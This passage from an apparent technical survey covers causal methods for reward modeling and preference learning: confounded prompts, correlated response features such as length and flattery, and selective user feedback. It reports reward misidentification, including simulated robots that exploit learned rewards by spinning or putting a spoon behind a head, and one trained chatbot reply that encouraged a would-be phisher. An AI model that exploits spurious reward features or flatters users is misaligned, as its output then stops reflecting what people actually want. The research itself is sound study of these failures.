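Tomlinson and colleagues tried weighting on hotel booking records from the travel site Expedia. The recorded traits, such as the number of children in the party, probably influence which hotels the site displays but hardly describe a person's taste in hotels, so weighting looked more credible than regression. A high price counted heavily against a hotel in the unweighted data, but much less after weighting in all four models they fitted. The researchers suggest that Expedia shows people hotels that already suit them, so people choose between similar options on price.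 Apparent context effects involving price also shrank but did not vanish. Nobody recorded what these customers would have booked from a random list, so the corrected estimates can't be checked directly.

Simulated data made it possible to test models on choices from random sets of options. As the link between people's tastes and the options shown grew stronger, three standard models got better at predicting held-out records from the same confounded source but worse at predicting choices from the random sets.

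The propensity for a self-written prompt has two parts. The developer can easily compute how likely its own model was to write the responses, but the probability that a particular person writes a particular prompt is difficult to obtain. Tomlinson and colleagues consider weighting plausible when an algorithm picks the options using variables that the analyst also has. They are doubtful when people find their own options by browsing, which is more like writing a prompt, because age and gender are unlikely to explain what people click on.

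When users' traits are not recorded, the options they saw may help to infer them. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped online shoppers by the products they had viewed and fitted a separate choice model to each group. This described purchases better than a method that looked for groups in the purchases alone. In the chatbot example, if each user has written 20 prompts, labelling those who wrote mostly niche prompts as experts would misclassify fewer than one user in 300. This assumes that there are two distinct types of user, and that the trait that shapes their prompts also shapes their preferences. It does not help with users who write only one prompt.

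### Breaking the link between prompt and objective in HH-RLHF

The HH-RLHF data are an extreme case of confounding because the rater's objective, helpfulness or harm, determined both the type of prompt the rater wrote and the standard for judging the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these data to test whether a reward model can learn what someone with one objective would choose on prompts written by people with the other.

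The original data contain no such choices, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an expanded version prepared for *Distributional Preference Learning*, which adds synthetic labels for the missing objective. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the objectives. In the first set, the prompt type matched the objective in half of the comparisons, so the two were unrelated. This share rose in steps to 100% in the last set, as in the original data.

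They trained three designs of reward model on each set, all of which used the same fixed numerical summaries of the text from the language model Llama 3 8B:

- The base model receives the objective as one more input to a single network.
- The multi-head model first turns the text into an internal representation that doesn't depend on the objective. It then passes this to one of two smaller networks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
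- The adversarial model adds a further network that tries to guess the objective from the representation. Training rewards the representation for making this guess fail, which pushes it to drop clues about the type of prompt.

The table gives the accuracy of each design on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of replies to a provocation.

| Training comparisons in which prompt type matches objective | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
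|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When the correlation was complete, all three designs scored below 55%, and the most elaborate scored lowest. Training on 10% mismatched comparisons (about 3,000) raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points and the base model's by 1.0. A better design therefore gained more from a small amount of overlap, but it still needed some. On matched cases, every design became more accurate as the correlation strengthened, with the adversarial model rising from 66.3% to 68.4%, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen an improvement.

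Adversarial training also assumes that the type of prompt has no effect of its own on what people want. If raters judge responses to provocative prompts by different standards, whatever their objective, a representation without clues to the prompt type lacks information needed to predict their preferences.

The experiment was easier than the real problem in one respect, because the models were given each rater's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually can't observe what a user is trying to achieve. The labels for mismatched cases are also synthetic, so accuracy on those cases measures agreement with generated labels rather than with human judgments of the responses. The comparison between levels of correlation is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

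### Adjusting for confounders in direct preference optimisation

Some researchers have tried to build the correction into language-model training itself. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, begin with the adjustment formula

P(y chosen over y′ if assigned at random) = Σ P(y chosen over y′ | x, u) P(u),

where the sum runs over the values u of a recorded confounder. This is standardisation again, and it gives 60% in the chatbot example. For HH-RLHF the confounder is the objective, helpfulness or harmlessness. For a second data set, built from Reddit posts and votes, it is the forum in which a post appeared. Le and colleagues assume that there are no unmeasured confounders, and they note that the correction will be incomplete if there are.

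The problem is how the method estimates the choice rate for each value u of the confounder. For every recorded comparison, the training procedure inserts each value into the prompt and trains the model to favour the same winner every time. This treats a choice that one rater made under one objective as the choice raters would make under both.

On the chatbot's niche prompts, this procedure would copy every expert's choice to non-experts and every non-expert's choice to experts. The best-fitting model would then predict that detail wins 78% of the time in each group, so the average over the groups would also be 78%, the figure that needed correcting. Le and colleagues derive their training objective as a bound on the adjusted one. They state that the bound is tight when the choice rate is the same for every value of the confounder, which is a case that needs no adjustment.

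In HH-RLHF, the copied labels would often favor the wrong reply. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two objectives did much worse than chance on the other, because helpful replies to provocations tend to be harmful. The original data also cover each prompt type under only one objective, so even if the formula were used correctly, there would be no recorded choices for estimating half of its terms.

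Le and colleagues report that their method ranked held-out HH-RLHF responses with 58% to 63% accuracy, 0.8 to 2.7 points higher than ordinary direct preference optimisation. On the Reddit data, the gains were 3 to 6 points. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons and a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. The held-out comparisons also come from the same confounded sources as the training data, so a higher score on them is not evidence that the method removed any confounding.

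Another language model also compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. The results mostly favoured the new method, though on HH-RLHF the largest model did worse with it than with the ordinary method. The judge was asked only which response was more helpful, even for prompts from the red-teaming task. In one published example, it preferred the new method's reply, which encouraged a would-be phisher to look for password-cracking software online.

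A different approach uses a small amount of randomised data to correct a large amount of confounded data. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, work with single texts and numerical ratings instead of paired comparisons. They are concerned about readers who choose their own texts. For instance, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to produce it.

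Their doubly robust method trains a predictor of ratings on whatever data are available, including confounded data. It then measures the predictor's average error on texts that readers received at random, giving more weight to texts that the new language model is likely to write, and corrects the predictions by that amount. In the chatbot example, a predictor trained on ordinary records would estimate that detail wins 78% of the time on niche prompts. A random sample of users would choose detail only 60% of the time on those prompts, so the method would subtract the 18-point error. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictor is badly wrong, as long as the assignment probabilities are known and the random sample could have included any text that the new model might write.

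Lin and colleagues treat crowdsourced data sets as randomised experiments, on the grounds that platforms assign texts to annotators at random. This assumption is reasonable when workers label texts from a fixed collection, but it does not hold for HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers wrote the prompts themselves.

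## When features of the responses move together

If the chatbot in the previous section had assigned prompts to users at random, its records could have been used to measure correctly how often people prefer the detailed answer, but not to determine why they prefer it. A rater chooses between whole texts, and a more detailed answer is usually longer, and often more accurate or more formal. A reward model has to score texts that nobody has compared, so its scores depend on which of these features it has learned to reward.

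An omitted variable is a cause of the choice that the model leaves out. Its effect shows up in the estimated effects of whichever features are correlated with it.

### How an omitted feature distorts the others

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much raters value length. Let ΔL and ΔA be the differences between two responses in length and accuracy, and suppose that the chance of choosing the first response is

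P = 0.5 + b_L ΔL + b_A ΔA.

(A straight line is easier to work with than the logistic curve, and close to it when the differences are small.) Longer answers tend to be more accurate, so we can divide the difference in accuracy into a part that goes with length and a remainder u that is uncorrelated with length:

ΔA = d ΔL + u, where d = Cov(ΔA, ΔL) / Var(ΔL).

Substituting this into the formula for P gives

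P = 0.5 + (b_L + b_A d) ΔL + b_A u.

An analyst who records only length will therefore estimate b_L + b_A d, where b_L is the effect of length, b_A is the effect of accuracy, and d is the average change in accuracy per unit of length. If length has no effect, each unit of accuracy raises the choice rate by 0.2, and accuracy rises by 0.5 per unit of length, then length appears to raise the choice rate by 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per unit. If raters instead disliked length, with an effect of −0.1 per unit, they would appear not to care about it.

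The figure of 0.1 predicts new choices well as long as longer answers remain more accurate. But training a language model on the scores can break that link, because padding an answer is easier than making it more accurate. The reward model would then predict a gain of 10 percentage points for each unit of padding, even though padding would not affect raters' choices.

In the Bradley–Terry model, leaving out a feature changes the estimated effects of the other features, even if it is unrelated to them. Suppose a detailed response scores 2 points higher than a brief one, and an unrecorded feature adds 2 to this gap in a random half of the pairs and subtracts 2 in the rest. The detailed response wins 98% of the time when the unrecorded feature adds to the gap and 50% when it subtracts from it. Overall it wins 74% of the time, so a model that omits the feature estimates the gap as 1.05 instead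 of 2.

If the analyst records accuracy as well as length, a regression on both recovers their true effects, 0.2 for accuracy and 0 for length. But if measurement error makes up half of the variation in recorded accuracy that length does not explain, the estimated effect of length is still 0.05 per unit.

This is normal for text, since an analyst can only approximate everything in a passage other than the feature of interest. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) proposes measures of how sensitive an estimate is to what the approximation misses, based on overlap and on fidelity, which is how well the approximation captures the rest of the text. Improving fidelity can reduce overlap. For example, a list of every claim in a response leaves out very little, but it also nearly determines the response's length, so few pairs of responses differ in length but not in claims.

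### Latent features and latent overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state what a reward model needs to score new texts correctly. They assume that a text affects the rater only through latent features, which have to be inferred from the words. Features of the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task, are written t here, and features of the response, such as its accuracy, tone or length, are written z.

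Sufficiency says that the features include everything that affects the rater's score R:

R(x, y) = R(t, z).

Latent overlap says that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in a comparison:

0 < P(T = t, Z = z, Z′ = z′) < 1.

Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, these assumptions give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | T = t, Z = z, Z′ = z′].

The rate at which people would choose y over y′ is thus the recorded rate among pairs with the same features, even if no rater has seen either text. These features must include the prompt's, because they can change what raters want from a response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more in a summary than in creative writing.

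In practice nobody has a complete list of the features, so the reward model has to learn them from the data. Its estimates will have omitted-variable bias if it misses a feature that matters. It can also learn a feature that only accompanies the real causes, in which case its scores will be wrong wherever one occurs without the other.

Overlap fails completely if two features always move together. Suppose accuracy rises by exactly 0.5 with every unit of length. Then any effects of length (b_L) and accuracy (b_A) that satisfy b_L + 0.5 b_A = 0.1 fit the records equally well. Raters may value accuracy at 0.2 and ignore length, value length at 0.1 and ignore accuracy, or value accuracy at 0.4 and length at −0.1.

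If the correlation ρ between the features is high but not perfect, their effects are identified but hard to estimate. In a linear regression, the number of comparisons needed for a given precision is proportional to 1 / (1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.63 requires 1.7 times as many comparisons as no correlation, and a correlation of 0.9 requires 5.3 times as many.

### Truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback

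Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how such correlations affect reward models. They used UltraFeedback, where each response has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They replaced the recorded preferences with labels that favoured the response with the higher weighted total, giving truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following a weight of 3/4. They then built training sets with different correlations between the two features. The reward models received only the texts and the labels.

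The table gives the share of unseen pairs that the models ordered correctly, in percent.

| Correlation in the training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs like the training data | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Test pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

As the training correlation rose, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on pairs where the correlation was reversed. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the 0.6 column is the most realistic.

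Some of the difference between the rows has another cause. Even when the training features were uncorrelated, the models did 4.8 points worse on the reversed pairs. In those pairs, a response that is better on one feature tends to be worse on the other, so the differences in total score are probably smaller and harder to detect.

The experiment shows weak estimation rather than a failure of identification, because some training pairs separated the two features even at a correlation of 0.9. More comparisons of the same kind would therefore help here, though slowly, and choosing pairs in which the features disagree would help faster.

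### Causal confusion in simulated robots

Causal confusion occurs when a learned model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. Researchers had already studied it in systems that imitate experts. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of it in rewards learned from preferences.

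Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch. Each task came with a true reward function, which they used to label 52,326 comparisons between recorded movements. They fitted a reward model to the labels, trained a robot to maximise the model's scores, and compared that robot with one trained on the true reward.

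| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing behaviour a higher score than the successful behaviour, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recorded data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored higher than one in the mouth.

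Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot's performance but did little for the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused a relevant input. Leaving out a relevant input could severely reduce performance. In another feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included the food and 4% when they did not. A robot trained on the true reward fed the person 99% of the time without any information about the food, so the omission lowered performance by making the learned reward worse.

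A formula generated these labels, and the reward models were small networks with at most a few dozen numerical inputs. In language models, the features that might be confused with what people value include length, formatting and flattery, and researchers have since proposed many ways to deal with them.

### Rewriting a response to change one feature

An obvious way to separate length from accuracy is to make a response longer without changing anything else. Language models can easily write the longer version, but they tend to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever it had been told to change.

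They demonstrated the problem with film reviews and a feature that should not matter, whether a review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with one. One such review scored −7.6 on a reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

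Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o turned the rewritten review back into one that began with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions are free of errors, so comparing them gives the right answer, zero. Averaged over many reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many errors they added, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

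The method works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the chosen feature. Corrected typing errors meet the first condition, but changes in content that accompany changes in length may not. If a rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens a text and removes them whenever it shortens one, the two rewritten versions differ in accuracy as well as length. With the earlier numbers, length would again appear to be worth 0.1 per unit.

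Rewriting responses twice gave much smaller estimates of length's effect on the scores of widely used reward models than comparing the average scores of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. However, their method measures what affects a reward model's scores, which may differ from what affects people's preferences.

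Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare people's choices with those of reward models. They made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on 39.4% of pairs.

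The training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses used a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. This doesn't show that people chose those responses because of the lists, since responses with lists may have been better in other ways.

Rewritten responses can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, added that feature to the rejected response, and kept the label. Further training on these pairs reduced the disagreement with raters from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon.

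Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, applied a similar idea to length alone. They started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and had a language model write versions of each response with the same meaning but a different length. They classified a pair as length-biased if most of these changes reversed a reward model's ranking of it, which was true of 47% of pairs. For each biased pair, they shortened the preferred response to match the other's length, relabelled the other as better, and trained on the result. They also trained on pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content.

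Kim and colleagues tested the reward models on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, using only those in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 25% of these pairs, and the retrained one did so in 49%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the retraining removed a strong tendency to favour long answers but did not enable the model to identify the answers people preferred. Even so, when language models were trained with the new scores, their win rate in an automatic evaluation that adjusts for length rose from 19% to 37%, and their answers became 45% shorter.

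A reward model, not a person, judged the shortened responses. The new labels come from the model's reversals of preference and the assumption that a choice that depends on length is a mistake. Kim and colleagues also assume that content and length can be changed separately, and that any preference between responses of equal length reflects the quality of their content. The last assumption would fail if tone or formatting also affected preferences.

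Methods like these require someone to name the unwanted features in advance. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by naming the wanted features instead. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. Because other features will change too, the researchers also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties. The answers may differ in length and style, but neither is relevant, so the reward model learns to give no weight to such differences by themselves.

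The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of 13% on safety and 7% on reasoning. It assumes that the language model's list includes every feature that affects the true reward. It also assumes that people would have no preference between the responses it labels as ties, but a person who received two irrelevant answers might well prefer the shorter one.

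### Penalising a named feature

It takes less work to leave the comparisons as they are and make the score depend less on the unwanted feature. Some researchers add a term to the reward model's training objective that penalises it for scoring, for example, long and short responses differently. Others estimate how the finished scores vary with length and subtract that effect.

Subtraction can remove useful information. In the earlier example, length appeared to be worth 0.1 per unit only because it was correlated with accuracy. If the reward model had no better measure of accuracy, subtracting 0.1 per unit would leave scores that don't reflect accuracy.

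Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a penalty can also replace one problem with another. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the score

r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens in y) / 100,

where tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and compared penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence that the model expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had changed neither figure. The likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them.

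Flattery may be linked to length as well. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although it did not significantly change flattery in their training runs.

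The usual tests would miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a tester using a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or makes the responses worse, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same, and produces each of these outcomes by changing only the starting language model. A tester can tell the outcomes apart by testing responses from the language model after training and measuring several features at once. None of the 30 studies of such corrections that they surveyed reported enough information to do this.

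They also retested a published correction that fits a curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters. Within prompts, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of those four the new correlation was stronger than the original.

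### Separating features inside the reward model

Other methods try to divide the reward model's internal representation of a text into a causal part, which should affect the score, and a non-causal part, which should not. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the final score depends only on the causal part. The method also uses adversarial training, like that tried on HH-RLHF in the previous section, to make the non-causal part less predictive of the reward. The study reports more robust reward models and better language models on mathematical and dialogue tasks, and less exploitation of length and flattery.

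This training rule cannot by itself determine which features are causal. In ordinary preference data, length and accuracy both predict the label, so a rule that removes every predictor of the reward from the non-causal part would push both into the causal part. Excluding length requires additional information, such as a separate label marking it as unwanted or data in which length and accuracy do not move together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw a similar conclusion from theoretical work on learned representations, which has shown that identifying causal features requires additional labels.

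Kim and colleagues' adversarial reward model gained from separation only when the training data contained some overlap. They also tested ODIN, which separates content from style by giving the reward model two outputs. On the Chatbot Arena pairs, ODIN agreed with people 46% of the time, close to their own method. But the language model trained with ODIN wrote short answers that won 12% of comparisons after adjustment for length, compared with 19% for the model trained on uncorrected scores.

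### Asking raters for their reasons

A rater who writes "I chose this one because it is more accurate" gives information that the choice alone does not. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) based a method on such statements in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, partly in response to the findings of Tien and colleagues. Suppose that in every comparison a robot picks up either a large red box or a small blue one, and the rater prefers the large red one. Size and colour are perfectly correlated, so the choices cannot show which matters, but the reason "because the box is larger" shows that size does.

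The method turns the robot's movement and the written reason into lists of numbers, φ and ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ.

Training makes the scores from φ∥ explain the rater's choice. One version of the method also pushes the scores from φ⊥ to be equal for both movements, so that colour cannot explain the choice.

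Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and they swapped the cubes' colours after training. When the task was to pick up a cube, an ordinary reward model trained on that task ordered 54% of the swapped pairs correctly. The version trained with reasons on two tasks ordered 82% correctly, and 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised its accuracy to 91%, while methods that made less use of the reasons, or none, improved only slightly.

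However, a program generated the reasons, and in the main cube experiment every reason was the same true statement. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to obtain. Reasons are also likely to be less precise when the items are texts. A rater who calls an answer "more thorough" may have noticed its additional facts or only its length. If raters do not know what influenced them, training on their explanations would replace one wrong attribution with another.

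Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting short reasons for preferences as an imperfect guide to the relevant features, especially for comparisons where the reward model is most uncertain about them. They also recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in one chosen feature, a design discussed in a later section.

### Is length a bias or a preference?

In the worked example, length was assumed to have no effect of its own. Whether that holds for real raters is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what the developer wants to know. If a language model writes longer answers in its usual way, accuracy rises too, and people choose the longer answers more often, by 0.1 per unit, but if it pads its answers, people are indifferent. A developer can control for accuracy to measure the effect of padding, but doing so would be a mistake when deciding whether to let the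 model write more.

A perfect experiment that varied length alone would show whether length changes people's choices, but not whether a reward model should reflect that effect. People may choose longer answers because they enjoy reading them or because they take length as a sign of effort, and their choices could be identical in either case. They may also choose a confident tone because they mistake it for accuracy, so that choice reflects their beliefs as well as their values.

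The value of agreement also depends on the situation. Someone who shares their first poem may value encouragement, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs to be told if they aren't. A fixed penalty on agreement treats both cases the same way.

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Applying this definition requires knowing the true reward, and they acknowledge that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are spurious. They observe that, in practice, anyone who sets out to remove a feature's influence has declared it spurious. Kim and colleagues declare length spurious, while Srivastava and colleagues leave the decision to a language model, which lists the attributes that matter.

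The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues shows how such a decision can increase disagreement with raters. Their raters favoured responses with lists about as often as the reward models did, but the additional training treated lists as a fault, and the models' disagreement with raters about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Disagreement about flattery, which the reward models had favoured less often than people did, rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe both results as overcorrection, which is right if the aim is to match people's choices. A developer who thinks people are better off without flattery could count the second result as a success, but would need to justify that view with something other than the preference data.

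## When users choose which model to use and whether to respond

An annotation firm can require its raters to judge every pair they receive, but ordinary chatbot users choose what to judge and when. Most read an answer and move on, while a few press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, copy the text or switch to another model. Developers can collect a lot of this feedback at little cost. In *WildReward*, for example, Peng, Qi and colleagues extracted 186,000 instances of feedback from a collection of chatbot conversations and trained a reward model on them. But a usage log contains feedback only from people who chose to respond, about models they chose to use, and both choices may depend on the opinions the developer wants to learn.

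### Satisfied users who stay silent

Suppose 1,000 users receive an answer, and 700 are satisfied. One in ten satisfied users presses thumbs-up, and three in ten dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The log then contains 70 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down, so 44% of the recorded ratings are positive, although 70% of users are satisfied.

Inverse probability weighting worked for self-written prompts when the log recorded expertise, but here it can leave the approval rate at 44%. The propensity is now the probability that a user responds. If an analyst predicts it from the text of the answer, the prediction is 16% for everyone, because 160 of the 1,000 users responded. Each record then gets a weight of 1/0.16 = 6.25, which turns 70 approvals into 437.5 and 90 complaints into 562.5, so the proportion of approvals doesn't change.

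The right weights would be 10 for an approval and 3.33 for a complaint, which give 700 and 300. To calculate them, the analyst would have to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, and therefore how many of the silent users are satisfied. Weighting by the text works only if

P(responds | text, opinion) = P(responds | text).

When this condition fails, statisticians call the data missing not at random.

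We cannot tell from the log whether satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Let s be the share of satisfied users, and let p₁ and p₀ be the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The log gives only two equations for these three unknowns, s × p₁ = 0.07 and (1 − s) × p₀ = 0.09. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to respond as satisfied users, s is 70%. If both groups are equally likely to respond, s is 44%, and if satisfied users are three times as likely, s is 21%.

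Without any assumption about the 840 silent users, they could all be dissatisfied or all be satisfied, so satisfaction lies between 7% (70 of 1,000) and 91% (910 of 1,000). A log of a million users with the same response rates would give the same range. Two models with such logs could not be ranked without further assumptions, because two ranges 84 points wide must overlap.

Assuming that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to respond as satisfied ones would narrow the possible satisfaction rate to between 44% and 91%. But the direction of the bias may differ between services. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite pattern in product recommendation, where low ratings are more likely to be missing. If satisfied users in the example responded 30% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%, recorded approval would be 88%.

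### Asking the silent users

A developer can narrow the range more by contacting a small random sample of the people who did not respond than by collecting many more button presses. In the example, 630 of the 840 silent users (75%) are satisfied. If 100 of these silent users all answer a follow-up question, the estimate for the whole population is 0.07 + 0.84 × 0.75 = 70%, plus or minus about 7 points.

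People can also ignore the follow-up. If 40% of the sample do so, and three-quarters of those who answer are satisfied, then without further assumptions the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. This range is much narrower than before, but its width still equals the share of the sample who didn't answer.

Another option is to ask users for a judgement at random moments, so that who gets asked doesn't depend on how strongly they reacted. They still remember the model's answer at that point, whereas they may have forgotten it a week later. People can still dismiss the request, and if half do, the range of possible results is 50 percentage points wide.

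Randomly varying how prominent the request is can also test for selective response. Suppose a random half of users see a more prominent request, and response rates in that half rise to 20% among satisfied users and 40% among dissatisfied ones. Recorded approval is then 54% in that half and 44% in the other. The two halves have the same opinions on average, so the difference is evidence that opinion affects who responds. Finding no difference would prove little, because if the prominent request had doubled both response rates, approval would have stayed at 44% even though response was selective.

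A developer can use a small unbiased sample to correct for bias in the large log. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use such a sample to correct the propensity model and then train on the biased ratings. In the example, once a random sample shows that 70% of users are satisfied, the developer can calculate that 0.07 / 0.7 = 10% of satisfied users and 0.09 / 0.3 = 30% of dissatisfied users respond. The developer can then use these rates to weight the rest of the log, as long as users respond at the same rates there. If people complain more readily about code than about recipes, the developer needs a separate sample for each.

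### CausalRM and its relatives

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues propose a way to train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes without such a sample. They note that this feedback contains errors and that users are more likely to respond to answers they feel strongly about. They change the training loss to address the errors, and weight each record using its propensity to address the selective response.

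Li and colleagues, who include several of CausalRM's authors, had already worked out a combination of these two corrections for recommender systems. Let ρ₀₁ be the chance that a satisfied user's feedback is negative by mistake, and ρ₁₀ the chance that a dissatisfied user's is positive. If ℓ(f, 1) and ℓ(f, 0) are the losses of a prediction f when the user is satisfied and dissatisfied, the corrected loss for a recorded approval is

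ℓ̃(f, 1) = [(1 − ρ₁₀) ℓ(f, 1) − ρ₀₁ ℓ(f, 0)] / (1 − ρ₀₁ − ρ₁₀).

A matching formula corrects the loss when the recorded feedback is disapproval. The corrected loss, averaged over the mistakes in the feedback, equals the loss that the user's true opinion would have given. The method then divides each record's loss by the propensity.

The first correction works well if everyone responds. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, and 10% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users press the wrong button. Recorded approval is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 64.5%. Subtracting 5 percentage points and dividing by 0.85 (0.9 − 0.05) recovers 70%.

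To estimate the error rates, Li and colleagues assume that at least one item would satisfy every user of a certain kind and at least one other would satisfy none of them. Under this assumption, only mistakes can keep approval of the first item below 100% or raise approval of the second above zero.

Neither correction changes the 44% estimate in the example of the silent users. Nobody in that example presses the wrong button, so an answer that satisfies everyone gets only approvals, however few people respond, and an answer that satisfies no one gets only complaints. The estimated error rates are therefore zero, which leaves the first correction nothing to adjust. The second has no effect because the propensity is 16% for everyone.

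An analyst could recover the true satisfaction rate of 70% from the recorded approval of 43.75% by assuming that 37.5% of satisfied users press thumbs-down by mistake, since 0.4375 / 0.625 = 0.70. But if half the users were satisfied with the next answer and response rates stayed the same, recorded approval would be 25%, and the same correction would give 40% instead of 50%.

CausalRM's propensity is the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. Weighting by that probability would work if users agreed about each response. Suppose 70% of responses satisfied every user who read them and 30% satisfied none. A user's opinion could then be predicted from the text, the propensities would be 10% for satisfying responses and 30% for unsatisfying ones, and weighting would recover the true satisfaction rate of 70%. Weighting fails when users disagree about the same response and their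 opinions affect whether they give feedback.

Wang, Pan and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench for language models trained with their method. Both benchmarks concern harmful output, so these gains are weak evidence about how the method handles answers that readers disagree about. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes unbiased losses for both reward models and direct preference optimisation. These losses address wrong labels, but in the example every recorded label is correct and most labels are missing.

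### When the log contains only approval

Clicks and copies are harder to interpret than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or simply had no use for a copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy part of a casual conversation. If 80% of users were satisfied with both, and only satisfied users copied anything, taking half of the factual answers and 5% of the conversational ones, the copy rates would be 40% and 4%. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad would score conversation far too low.

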